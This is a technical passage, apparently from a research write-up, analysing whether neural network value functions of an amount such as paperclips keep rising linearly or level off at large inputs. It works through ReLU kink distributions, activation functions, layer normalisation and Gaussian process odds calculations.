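| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.064% |

Each unit's kink falls independently of the others. In a network of ten units with normal weights, there is about a 52% chance that every kink lies within 10 of zero.

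Holmes's third distribution is spherical: the added numbers are again uniform between −T and T, but the input weights form a single vector that is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius T. For R up to 1, the expected number of kinks within R of zero is about R × √(2w/π). With 1,000 units, about 25 kinks fall within distance 1, compared with 500 for the other two distributions. Holmes reads this as a strong tendency towards few kinks, but the kinks still exist, and most lie far from zero because each weight in a ball of many dimensions is typically only about T/√w, which makes −b/a large.

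The added numbers and the input weights can have different spreads. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (Sahs, Pyle and colleagues, 2020) shows that with normally distributed weights, half the kinks lie within σb/σa of zero, where σb is the standard deviation of the added numbers and σa is that of the input weights. This ratio sets the network's scale for x, so doubling all the added numbers moves every kink twice as far from zero.

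Kinks also spread farther from zero in deeper layers. Özkan and Hirsch proved that in a wide network, the kinks from layer ℓ follow the same arctan rule with σb × √(ℓ/2) as the unit. This holds under He scaling, a standard choice of weight sizes that keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. The expected share of a layer's kinks more than 10σb from zero is 4.5% for the first layer, 13% for the eighth and 24% for the thirty-second. Kogan and colleagues had earlier derived the same positions for infinitely wide networks, apart from numbering the layers differently.

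### Distant ceilings

Random networks therefore seldom produce a ceiling far from zero. Suppose a network has one layer of 1,000 units and normal weights with σa = σb, and x counts single paperclips. The chance that any kink falls between 500,000 and 2 million is about 1 in 2,100. Such a kink would also be too weak to flatten a typical line. Sahs and colleagues' formulas show that the average change of slope at a kink shrinks with distance from zero. It is about a tenth of its value at zero for a kink at 10, and about a millionth for a kink at a million.

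The obstacle disappears if x counts millions of paperclips, because the same ceiling is then at x = 1, where kinks are common. A ceiling is near or distant only relative to σb/σa, so the result of a measurement depends on the units of the network's input.

A finite range breaks the tie from the sign count for the same reason. With ten units and normal weights, the output is exactly straight from 0 to 100 in about 1 draw in 960. It is exactly flat from 10 to 100 less often, in about 1 draw in 1,370, because a unit that turns off after 10 keeps part of that range from being flat. If the output only has to be flat from 50 to 100, the figure is 1 in 1,060.

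Training data can make the difference much larger. Suppose the data show a straight, sloping line from 0 to 5, and there are no data beyond 5. In the same ten-unit network, the odds are then about 450 to 1 in favour of a curve that stays straight forever over one that eventually becomes exactly flat. Staying straight still requires each unit to be always on or always off, which has probability 1/2 per unit. Levelling off after 5 requires each unit either to be always off (probability 1/4) or to turn off beyond 5 (probability about 0.03).

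The figure of 450 is an overstatement because it again counts exact events. Only about 31% of the curves that fit these data stay straight forever. Nearly all the rest change slope beyond 5 without becoming exactly flat, and with a reasonable tolerance some of them would count as saturating and others as linear. But far kinks are rare and weak under any tolerance, so a curve still climbing at 5 is unlikely to level off later.

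Holmes's calculations leave out training data, which might put kinks where random weights would not. He expects similar results when a network has many more weights than it needs to fit its data, but he did not prove this. Sahs and colleagues found that networks have more trouble fitting a target that bends far from zero, and that kinks move towards the target's bends during training. Examples of an agent's values levelling off at a distant amount could therefore teach a network the ceiling, although the starting distribution would make it harder to learn.

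### A short formula that networks seldom produce

Holmes gives the sawtooth |x − ⌊x⌋ − 1/2|, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number, as an example of a curve with a short formula and low prior mass. The curve falls from 1/2 to 0 and climbs back to 1/2 over each unit of x, and its formula is the same length however many teeth the range includes. A network with one hidden layer needs a separate kink for each change of direction, so between 0 and 100 it needs 199 evenly spaced kinks, which alternately raise and lower the slope by 2.

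Random weights rarely put kinks where the sawtooth has them. With normal weights and σa = σb, only about 0.3% of kinks fall between 50 and 100, where the sawtooth has about 100. A network would need about 31,000 units to have enough kinks there on average, and those kinks would still have to be evenly spaced and change the slope by the right amounts. Holmes concludes that "geometric" simplicity, meaning few kinks or kinks clustered together, may describe the bias of these networks better than formula length. The line is simple in this sense, and so is min(x, c) if the ceiling c is not too large.

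Holmes cites Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda's *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) as evidence that the sawtooth is also hard to learn. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on points from several simple curves, including a sine wave, at values of x between −5 and 5. ReLU networks could fit the sine wave within that range, but continued in a straight line outside it. This is evidence about extending a pattern beyond the training data rather than fitting it. A finite ReLU network cannot repeat a wave forever, because its output is a straight line after its last kink.

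Deep networks can make a sawtooth with fewer units than shallow ones. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) describes a construction by Telgarsky in which a ReLU network with k layers, each only a few units wide, produces a sawtooth with about 2^k teeth between 0 and 1. One layer can fold the range in half, so each further layer doubles the number of teeth. Much shallower networks of moderate width cannot approximate this curve closely. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) attributes this advantage to weights that magnify the signal at every layer. It proves that when ReLU networks have a single input and a suitable norm limits the size of their weights, depth adds almost nothing to what they can represent.

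Telgarsky's construction shows that some weights produce the sawtooth, but not that random weights often do. The sawtooth requires each fold to line up with the one before it. Kogan and colleagues found that wide random networks average only about one kink per unit, however many layers they have, so the number of kinks does not double with each layer.

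## How activation functions and normalisation layers shape values at large quantities

Counting signs and kinks works only for networks whose output consists of straight pieces. Many networks use other activation functions or rescale their internal signals, and these choices often affect the value assigned to very large amounts more than the weights do. In some designs every value curve eventually levels off, whatever the weights, while in others almost none do.

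### What follows from the architecture alone

A finite ReLU network is a straight line beyond its last kink. For a network with one hidden layer of w units, that line is exactly flat with probability only 2^−w, by the earlier sign count. Nearly every random ReLU network is therefore linear at large x with a non-zero slope, which is as likely to be negative as positive.

A tanh unit computes tanh(ax + b), which approaches 1 as x grows if a is positive and −1 if a is negative. If the first layer consists of such units, each of its outputs approaches a fixed value. The later layers then receive almost the same input at x = 10^9 as at x = 10^12, so the network's output also approaches a fixed value, even if those layers use ReLU. For example, u = 5 + 2 tanh(x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) levels off at 10 for large positive x and at 0 for large negative x. The same argument applies to erf, another S-shaped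 curve that runs from −1 to 1.

The curve can level off slowly, because a unit with a tiny input weight keeps rising or falling over a long range of x. In a wide layer of tanh units whose input weights and biases are drawn from the standard normal distribution, the typical distance between the output and its final level shrinks in proportion to 1/√x. As a share of the typical total change from x = 0, this distance is about 25% at x = 10, 8% at x = 100, and 2.5% at x = 1,000.

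Layer normalisation limits the output in a different way. It takes the d numbers in a layer, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting numbers z1, …, zd have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. If the network's output u is a weighted sum of them plus a constant b, a bound follows in two lines:

z1² + … + zd² = d, so the list z has length √d;

|u| = |w1z1 + … + wdzd + b| ≤ ‖w‖ × √d + |b|.

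Here ‖w‖ is the length of the list of output weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a weighted sum is never larger than the length of the list of weights times the length of the list of numbers being weighted. With 128 units in the layer, ‖w‖ = 1 and b = 0, the output stays between −11.3 and 11.3, whether x is one paperclip or a trillion. Many implementations also multiply each normalised number by a learned weight and add another, but this only changes the values of w and b in the bound.

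When the layers before the normalisation use ReLU, the output is not only bounded but normally approaches a limit. For large enough x, each number entering the normalisation equals pi × x + qi. The normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which also grows in proportion to x unless all the slopes pi are equal, so x cancels and the limit depends only on the ratios of the slopes. The gap between the output and its limit shrinks like 1/x.

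These arguments assume that the whole signal passes through the tanh layer or the normalisation, but a residual connection can carry a growing signal around either one. A network with tanh units and residual connections may therefore have no ceiling. In language models, the position of the normalisation affects whether there is a ceiling.

### How soon trained ReLU networks become straight

Every ReLU network has a last kink, after which it is linear, but the architecture alone does not determine where that kink falls. A trained network could in principle bend many times beyond the range of its data before becoming linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon trained networks become linear beyond that range.

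Their theorem covers a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained from random weights by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps to minimise squared error. Along any direction away from zero, the slope of the trained network approaches a constant. At distance R from zero, the slope differs from that constant by at most an amount proportional to 1/R. In random networks with normal weights, the share of kinks more than R from zero also falls roughly as 1/R.

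Xu and colleagues then tested finite networks with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units, trained on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions of one, two or eight inputs. In over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to about 100 evenly spaced predictions along each one, starting at the edge of the training data. R², which is 1 when the predictions lie exactly on a line, was above 0.99 for more than 96% of the fits.

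That test is fairly demanding, because a network that had continued a √x or log x curve would usually have failed it. A straight line fitted to √x between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.98, and one fitted to log x over the same range has about 0.92. But R² measures how straight the predictions are, not how steep they are, so a line that rises by a thousandth per paperclip scores as well as one that rises by 1.

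Of the four targets, the square root is most like a value function because it has diminishing returns. The networks fitted this curve within the training range but did not continue it beyond that range. A ReLU network trained on examples of diminishing returns up to some amount thus continues in a nearly straight line past that amount, so it overvalues larger amounts relative to the pattern in its data.

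Xu and colleagues proved that the network recovers a linear target function everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from zero. With a single input, the data must include both positive and negative amounts. Data about paperclips include only positive amounts, so they don't meet this condition, although the larger amounts do lie in the direction the data cover. In experiments, networks extrapolated linear targets accurately when the data covered all directions, but much less accurately when some were missing.

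The researchers also trained tanh networks on several targets, using inputs between −100 and 100 for some of them and testing up to 200. These networks extrapolated a tanh curve well if the training range was wide enough, but not the other targets, including straight lines. Each kind of network extrapolates well on curves that resemble its own activation function.

### GELU networks diverge on both sides

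Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, which gives nearly z for large positive z and nearly 0 for large negative z. A single GELU unit is therefore flat on one side, so one might expect a GELU network to grow in one direction and level off in the other.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a network's output usually grows as x moves away from zero in either direction. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. After training, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The first group turns on as x increases and the second as x decreases, so each side has units that keep growing. Far from zero, the output had a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the target's slopes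 of 6 and −6 at the edges of the data. At x = 200, the network gave about 1,100, while the target is 40,000.

The researchers repeated the measurement with widths from 4 to 128 units, and 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. In the exception, every input weight ended up positive, so the output levelled off on the left. Levelling off on the right would require every input weight to be negative, so a random GELU network with one hidden layer of width w has a 2^−w chance of doing so, the same as a ReLU network.

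For comparison, Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, S-shaped like tanh but running from 0 to 1, on the same data. Its output levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in its data was 9. A ceiling that comes from the activation function can therefore be far from the values in the training data. An agent with this as its value function would value some amounts beyond its training data more than twice as highly as any amount within it.

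### How one normalisation layer changes a trained network

The bound ‖w‖ × √d + |b| depends on the output weights, which training can enlarge. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, asked whether trained networks stay within a limit set by the data and the architecture. They used the same theory of infinitely wide networks as Xu and colleagues. In that theory, the output of a trained network at x, averaged over random starting weights, is a weighted sum with one term for each training input x1, …, xn:

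average output at x = α1 × Θ(x, x1) + … + αn × Θ(x, xn).

The training data determine the numbers α1 to αn. Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at another. For each weight, take the output's derivative with respect to that weight at both inputs and multiply the two; Θ is the sum of these products over all weights.

A single ReLU unit shows why the kernel grows. If u = v × max(0, ax), with a and x positive, the derivative is ax with respect to v and vx with respect to a. For a training input x1, the kernel is (a² + v²) × x × x1, so a training step at x1 changes the output at x = 1,000 a hundred times as much as at x = 10. Ziomek and colleagues prove that the kernel of a wide ReLU network also grows in proportion to x, however many layers it has. For some training sets, the average output of the trained network therefore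 grows without limit. Their proof builds such a set from inputs that point in broadly the same direction, as positive amounts always do.

Layer normalisation stops the kernel from growing with the size of the input. Larger inputs no longer produce larger signals after the normalisation, which also divides the derivatives for the weights before it by the size of the signal. The kernel of any input with itself then stays below a constant C, and by Cauchy–Schwarz so does the kernel of any two inputs. The average output is therefore at most C × (|α1| + … + |αn|), which does not depend on x. One normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network is enough for this bound, and an extended version of the theorem covers GELU.

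Ziomek and colleagues give an explicit limit that grows with the square root of the largest training value. This cannot be right in general, because multiplying every training value by 100 multiplies the average output by 100. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that a finite limit exists, which follows from the weighted sum above.

Tests of the theory used small networks with one input and two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The targets were a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic, and each design was trained from five random starts. Without normalisation, the networks continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data. With normalisation, the output soon levelled off outside the data, even when the target was a straight line. It made little difference whether the normalisation was at the first hidden layer, the last or all of them.

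Normalisation determines how a network behaves outside the range of its training data, and levelling off there can make predictions better or worse, depending on the task. In another experiment, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from examples with a small surface area, then tested them on larger ones. Normalisation raised R² on the larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50, while the scores on small proteins barely changed. The researchers note that continuing a linear trend would be correct for other data.

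The guarantee depends on how the network reaches its weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that it fails if one allows any weights that minimise the training error. For a single input, their construction uses a layer whose four units carry K, x, −x and −K, where K is a large constant. The average is 0 and the variance is (K² + x²)/2. As long as x is much smaller than K, normalisation divides by nearly the same number every time, and the next layer can undo the division. The output is

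u = x / √(1 + x²/K²).

With K = 10^6, this curve is a smooth version of min(x, 10^6). It is 0.5% below the straight line at 100,000 and never reaches a million. Each network of this kind has a ceiling, but the ceiling rises with K, so no single limit covers all the networks that fit the data. The construction needs constants and output weights of around a million. Ordinary random weights are essentially never that large, and gradient descent on infinitely wide networks does not reach such solutions.

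### Whether networks drift towards a constant instead

Other experiments seem to contradict linear extrapolation. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and gave them increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. To score how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily that model succeeded, the closer the main network's predictions came to the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, that answer is the average of the training values.

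In the example most like a value function, a network learned to predict the reward for each of eleven actions. Ten of the actions assigned an image to a class, earning 1 if correct and −4 if wrong, and the eleventh was to abstain, earning 0. If the ten classes are equally common, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often.

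Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signals inside the network. Training leaves each layer responsive to a few directions. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so their signals shrink from layer to layer, and the constants that the layers add then dominate the output. The researchers calculated what a late layer would output with its incoming signal set to zero and found that it was close to the best constant answer. They found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

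Suppose the training data show u = x for amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100. The average training value is 50, so a network that drifted in this way would value a million paperclips at about 50, less than it would value 100 paperclips. Unlike min(x, c), its value function would fall before levelling off, so the agent would prefer a moderate amount to a very large one.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results by restricting linear divergence to networks that have no normalisation and can output any number. A network that outputs probabilities cannot diverge, because no probability exceeds 1. This explains many of the image classifiers but not the reward predictor, whose outputs have no such limit. Ziomek and colleagues suggest another reason. When inputs have very many dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size. Most pairs of training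 examples are also nearly at right angles, so the data seldom meet the condition that guarantees unlimited growth.

A more basic difference is that an unfamiliar input need not be large. A noisy photograph has pixel values of ordinary size in an unusual arrangement, whereas a million paperclips is a familiar kind of input multiplied by a large number. Kang and colleagues' theory covers inputs of length at most 1 and ReLU networks in which only the last layer may add a constant. Apart from that constant, multiplying such a network's input by 100 multiplies its output by 100. The output can therefore be small for an unfamiliar image and still grow without limit as the image gets brighter.

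A single number x has only two directions, positive and negative, and the training data already include the positive one. For a plain ReLU network that receives an amount as one number, the direct experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Ziomek and colleagues are therefore better evidence than the drift in image networks, and they suggest that the output continues in a straight line. If a system instead receives a description of the amount in words or pictures, its input has many dimensions, and a huge amount may produce an unfamiliar input rather than a large one. The output could then drift towards an average.

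### What remains to be measured in a finite range

No agent will ever have infinitely many paperclips, so the limit of its value function at infinity matters less than it seems to. Over any finite range, each design can produce a curve that looks linear or saturating, even if it rules out that shape in the limit.

| Network | Beyond every finite range | An exception within a range |
| --- | --- | --- |
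| ReLU or GELU | straight line, slope almost never zero | min(x, 100) + 0.001x rises by less than 1% between 100 and 1,000 |
| tanh in the first layer | constant | 10^6 × tanh(x/10^6) stays within 0.4% of x up to 100,000 |
| layer normalisation before the output | bounded, usually approaching a constant | x/√(1 + x²/10^12) stays within 0.5% of x up to 100,000 |

These exceptions exist, but the architecture alone doesn't determine how often random weights produce them. The tanh example needs an input weight of a millionth and an output weight of a million, so it has essentially no prior mass under standard normal weights. But if x is measured in millions of paperclips, a typical tanh network is nearly linear up to 100,000 paperclips (x = 0.1) and has clearly begun to level off by 100 million (x = 100). For a tanh network, the absolute size of the weights matters as well as the ratio σb/σa,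 because larger input weights make every unit approach its limit at smaller x.

The form of the input can also change the shape of the final curve. A ReLU network that receives log(1 + x) instead of x eventually becomes linear in log(1 + x). Plotted against x, its output has diminishing returns but no ceiling, so it is neither linear nor saturating. In a different setting, Xu and colleagues found that this kind of preprocessing helped networks predict the motion of bodies under gravity. The networks handled unfamiliar masses and distances only after the researchers built a suitable nonlinear function into the input. Researchers measuring value curves therefore have to report how the network receives the amount, along with the range, the activation function and the position of any normalisation. Once these are fixed, they still need to find how much prior mass lies near each curve over that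 range. For very wide networks, the Gaussian process formula can give this without sampling any weights.

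## Computing the odds with the Gaussian process formula

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions, one from each hidden unit. If the weights are random and independent, then by the central limit theorem the output at any x approaches a normal distribution as the number of units grows, and the outputs at several inputs approach a joint normal distribution. A random function that is jointly normal at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. Here its mean is zero everywhere, so the kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, fully determines the process.

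Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived exact kernels for two activation functions, one of them erf. His argument covers one hidden layer of units with bounded outputs. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extends the infinite-width limit to several hidden layers, and *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves it for fully connected networks with any activation function in practical use, including ReLU, as long as the biases are normally distributed. With one hidden layer, the kernel is exact at any width, as *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) notes for erf, and many units are necessary only for the network's outputs to be normally distributed.

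The kernel gives the probability density of a curve's values without any sampling. Let y be the list of a curve's values at n inputs, and let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values for those inputs. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, gives the formula for noisy observations. Without noise it becomes

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π,

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of K and |K| is its determinant. The quadratic term yᵀK⁻¹y is large for combinations of values that random networks seldom produce. The other two terms depend on the inputs but not on the values, so they cancel when two curves y and y′ are compared at the same inputs:

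log odds of y over y′ = ½ (y′ᵀK⁻¹y′ − yᵀK⁻¹y).

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. A lead of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 3 nats means about 20 to 1.

### Kernels for ReLU and erf

The examples below use one hidden layer whose input weights and biases all have variance 1, with no constant added to the output. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, give a ReLU kernel that depends on the lengths of two input vectors and the angle θ between them:

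k = (1/π) × length × length′ × [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the amount x becomes the vector (1, x). The product of the two lengths and sin θ is then |x − x′|, and the product of the lengths and cos θ is 1 + xx′. This gives

ReLU: k(x, x′) = (1/π) [|x − x′| + (π − |arctan x − arctan x′|)(1 + xx′)].

Williams's formula, with the same variances, becomes

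erf: k(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[2(1 + xx′) / √((3 + 2x²)(3 + 2x′²))].

The two formulas use different conventions for the output weights. In a layer of w units, the output weights have variance 1/w for erf and 2/w for ReLU, because Cho and Saul include a factor of 2 in their definition. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) omits this factor, so it has 1/(2π) where Cho and Saul have 1/π. Omitting it halves the ReLU kernel and doubles all the ReLU log odds below, but doesn't change which curve is favoured.

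The kernels also show how large the outputs tend to be. For ReLU, k(x, x) = 1 + x², so the output's standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to x. For erf, k(x, x) stays below 1. In *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) drew sample functions from the erf kernel and noted that these functions should tend to a constant at large positive or negative x.

### A straight line against a corner

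The smallest useful comparison uses three inputs, x = 0, 1 and 2. The line u = x takes the values (0, 1, 2), and the saturating curve u = min(x, 1) takes the values (0, 1, 1). The two curves have the same initial slope. The table gives the kernel values.

| Inputs | ReLU | erf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.4646 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0683 | 0.3455 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.2842 | 0.2264 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.5903 |
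| 1 and 2 | 3.0111 | 0.6000 |
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 0.7264 |

For example, the ReLU entry for 0 and 1 is (1/π)[1 + (π − π/4)] = 0.3183 + 0.75. Both curves are zero at x = 0, so after inverting K only the values a = u(1) and b = u(2) matter. The quadratic terms are

ReLU: 17.577a² − 17.196ab + 4.504b²

erf: 32.263a² − 45.210ab + 17.461b².

For ReLU, the line (a = 1, b = 2) scores 1.20 and the saturating curve (a = 1, b = 1) scores 4.88. Half the difference is 1.84 nats, or odds of 6.3 to 1 in favour of the line. For erf, the line scores 11.69 and the saturating curve scores 4.51. Half the difference is 3.59 nats, or odds of 36 to 1 in favour of the saturating curve.

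The erf result partly reflects the size of the values rather than the shape of the curve. At x = 2 the erf outputs have a standard deviation of √0.7264 = 0.85, so a value of 2 is improbable for a curve of any shape. Utility has no natural unit, so we can just as reasonably give both curves the same total rise and compare (0, ½, 1) with (0, 1, 1). Halving every value of the line divides its quadratic term by four, to 0.30 for ReLU and 2.92 for erf, while the saturating curve's terms stay at 4.88 and 4.51. The line is then favoured under both kernels, by 2.29 nats for ReLU (about 10 to 1) and 0.80 nats for erf (2.2 to 1).

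So the erf result reverses even though the network is unchanged. With the saturating curve fixed at (0, 1, 1), the erf network favours the line for any slope below 0.62, and the ReLU network favours it for slopes up to 2.02.

The size of a lead is even less stable than its direction. Shrinking both curves in the slope-matched comparison to a tenth of their height divides every quadratic term by 100, so the 3.59-nat lead under erf becomes 0.036 nats, which is nearly even odds. A lead in nats therefore means little unless something outside the calculation, such as training data, fixes the unit of value.

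### Predicting values at larger amounts

We can use the same formulas to work out how a curve is likely to continue from known values. If we keep only the random networks with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = a = 1, the quadratic term depends only on b = u(2), so b is normally distributed. Its mean is the value that minimises the term, and its variance is 1 divided by the coefficient of b². For ReLU the mean is 17.196/(2 × 4.504) = 1.91 and the standard deviation is 1/√4.504 = 0.47. For erf they are 1.29 and 0.24.

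The earlier odds also follow from these figures. The line and the saturating curve agree at x = 0 and x = 1, so the odds depend only on how far each is from the predicted mean at x = 2. Under ReLU, the line's value of 2 is 0.19 standard deviations from the mean and the saturating curve's value of 1 is 1.93 away. Half the difference of the squares is 1.84, which is the natural log of the odds in favour of the line. Under erf, the line is 2.95 standard deviations from the mean and the saturating curve is 1.23 away, so the odds favour the saturating curve.

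For x = 10, the ReLU kernel gives k(0, 10) = 3.715, k(1, 10) = 11.464 and k(10, 10) = 101. We account for u(0) = 0 first and then for u(1) = 1:

- The variance left at x = 1 is 2 − 1.0683² = 0.8587.
- The covariance left between x = 1 and x = 10 is 11.464 − 1.0683 × 3.715 = 7.495.
- The mean at x = 10 is 7.495/0.8587 = 8.73.
- The variance at x = 10 is 101 − 3.715² − 7.495²/0.8587 = 21.8, so the standard deviation is 4.67.

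The same steps for erf give a mean of 1.34 and a standard deviation of 0.58.

| Amount | ReLU: mean (standard deviation) | erf: mean (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 2 | 1.91 (0.47) | 1.29 (0.24) |
| x = 10 | 8.73 (4.67) | 1.34 (0.58) |

On average, the ReLU curves keep rising by about 0.85 per unit, slightly less steeply than the line through the two known points. Individual curves vary widely, but only about 2% of them have a value between 0.5 and 1.5 at x = 10, as a curve that levelled off at 1 would. Under erf, the chance of a value above 5 at x = 10 is about 1 in 10 billion. With two data points, each network's prior almost entirely determines what happens at large amounts.

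### Adding points between the points

Three points do not determine a curve. The values (0, 1, 2) fit both u = x and min(x, 2), which saturates. Likewise, (0, 1, 1) fits both a curve with a corner and one that rises above 1 and comes back down. Adding the inputs ½ and 1½ rules out some of these alternatives. The next table gives the quadratic terms at all five inputs for three curves that pass through 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The third is a smooth saturating curve that levels off at about 1.58.

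| Curve | ReLU | erf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1.27 | 18.26 |
| min(x, 1) | 10.67 | 26.74 |
| (1 − e^(−x)) / (1 − e^(−1)) | 2.81 | 3.73 |

With five points, the line beats min(x, 1) under both kernels, by 4.70 nats for ReLU and 4.24 for erf. The erf result from three points has reversed again, this time with the slopes still matched. Erf networks still favour smooth levelling off, with the smooth saturating curve beating the line by 7.26 nats. They seldom produce the sharp corner, which three widely spaced points could not detect. Under ReLU, the line leads the smooth curve by only 0.77 nats, or 2.2 to 1.

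As the points get closer together, the quadratic term of a curve either approaches a finite limit or grows without limit. Under ReLU, the term for u = x never exceeds 2, however many points we add. This is because x equals the average of 2a × max(0, ax + b) over the random input weight a and bias b, which limits the term to the average of 2a². The term for min(x, 1) grows without limit, because an infinitely wide network spreads its kinks so thinly that it has no exact corners. Under erf, both terms grow without limit, because only perfectly smooth, bounded curves have a finite limit, while min(x, 1) has a corner and an exact straight line is unbounded.

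*Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) proves that a Gaussian process shifted by a curve with no finite limit has no density with respect to the original process. So with enough points, the formula would give arbitrarily large ReLU odds for x over min(x, 1). This would show only that exact corners are impossible, and a value function can saturate without an exact corner.

### From density to mass within a tolerance

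Prior mass and density can give very different odds, because mass includes every curve within a tolerance, while density describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the listed values. For the earlier random networks with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, we can count a curve as linear if u(2) is within ½ of 2 and as saturating if it is within ½ of 1. Under ReLU, 70% count as linear and 19% as saturating, so linear is still favoured, but the odds fall from 6.3:1 by density to 3.7:1 by mass. Under erf, 20% count as linear and 80% as saturating, so saturating is still favoured, but the odds fall from 36:1 to 4.1:1.

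A known inequality, quoted in *Convergence Rates for Kernel Regression in Infinite Dimensional Spaces* (2016), bounds the mass near a curve at every tolerance. The mass is between e^(−L/2) and 1 times the mass near the zero function, where L is the limit of the curve's quadratic term. For u = x under ReLU, L is at most 2, so the line has at least 1/e, or 37%, of the mass near the zero function. A saturating curve has at most as much mass as the zero function, so it can be at most 2.7 times as probable as u = x in this network, over any finite range and at any tolerance. The inequality doesn't limit how much more probable the line can be than a saturating curve.

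This guarantee also depends on the unit of value. The line u = 3x has a limit of up to 18 instead of 2, so the inequality guarantees it only e^(−9) (about 1/8,000) of the mass near zero.

### How weight sizes and depth change the result

All the figures so far use unit variances. The table repeats the slope-matched comparison at three points for erf. The input weights and biases share a single variance, which changes with each repeat, while the output weights keep unit variance.

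| Variance of input weights and biases | Curve ahead under erf | Lead in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | line | 42 |
| 0.25 | line | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | saturating | 3.1 |
| 1 | saturating | 3.6 |
| 10 | saturating | 2.4 |

Small weights keep each erf unit in the middle of its range, where it is almost linear. They also make the outputs small, so values of 1 and 2 are improbable for either curve, which exaggerates the lead. The answer changes between variances of 0.25 and 0.5.

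With ReLU, by contrast, multiplying the variance of both the input weights and the biases by 10 multiplies the whole kernel by 10, which divides every log odds by 10 without changing its sign. The size of the biases relative to the input weights matters more, because it determines how far from zero the kinks fall. If the input weights stay the same, cutting the standard deviation of the biases to a tenth raises the log odds in favour of the line from 1.84 to about 76 nats, because few kinks then fall near x = 1. Making the standard deviation ten times as large also raises the log odds, to 5.6 nats.

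*Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) gives the rule for computing each layer's kernel from the previous one. Adding a second hidden layer with unit-variance biases and the same weight scaling reduces the line's lead under ReLU from 1.84 to 0.87 nats and increases the saturating curve's lead under erf from 3.59 to 7.39 nats.

*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar contrast on Boolean functions. The bias towards simple functions more or less held for ReLU networks, but for networks of S-shaped units, changing the weight variance and depth could make it arbitrarily weak. A single figure therefore can't describe the preference of "erf networks", but the sign of the ReLU result has been the same at every variance and depth tried so far.

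### Finite networks and feature learning

Real networks have finite width, and Williams expected their difference from the Gaussian process to shrink in proportion to 1/√w. On data with a single input, he found that finite erf networks usually needed hundreds of units to perform similarly to the infinite one, though ten were sometimes enough. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that Gaussian processes very closely reproduce the probabilities that finite networks assign to training data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) used Gaussian process estimates of these probabilities to test SGD.

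*Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* shows that, even at infinite width, the kernel depends on the shape of the first layer's starting distribution, while in later layers only the variance of the weights matters. A network with a single hidden layer and uniformly distributed input weights, as in PyTorch's default, therefore needs a different kernel from the two above.

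A more serious limitation is that the kernel depends only on the architecture and the weight distribution, so data cannot change it. Conditioning on data changes how the hidden units' outputs combine, but the infinite population of units stays the same. Researchers therefore say that such networks do not learn features. In a finite ReLU network, however, training can also move the kinks.

Gradient descent on an infinitely wide network has the same limitation, but its predictions differ from those of conditioning. Ziomek and colleagues describe how the neural tangent kernel stays constant throughout training in this limit and replaces k in the formula for the average prediction. In the ReLU example, if both layers train at the same rate on u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the average prediction is 1.68 at x = 2 and 6.90 at x = 10, compared with 1.91 and 8.73 from conditioning. The predictions keep rising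 under both methods, but less steeply under gradient descent.

### Designing a fuller sweep

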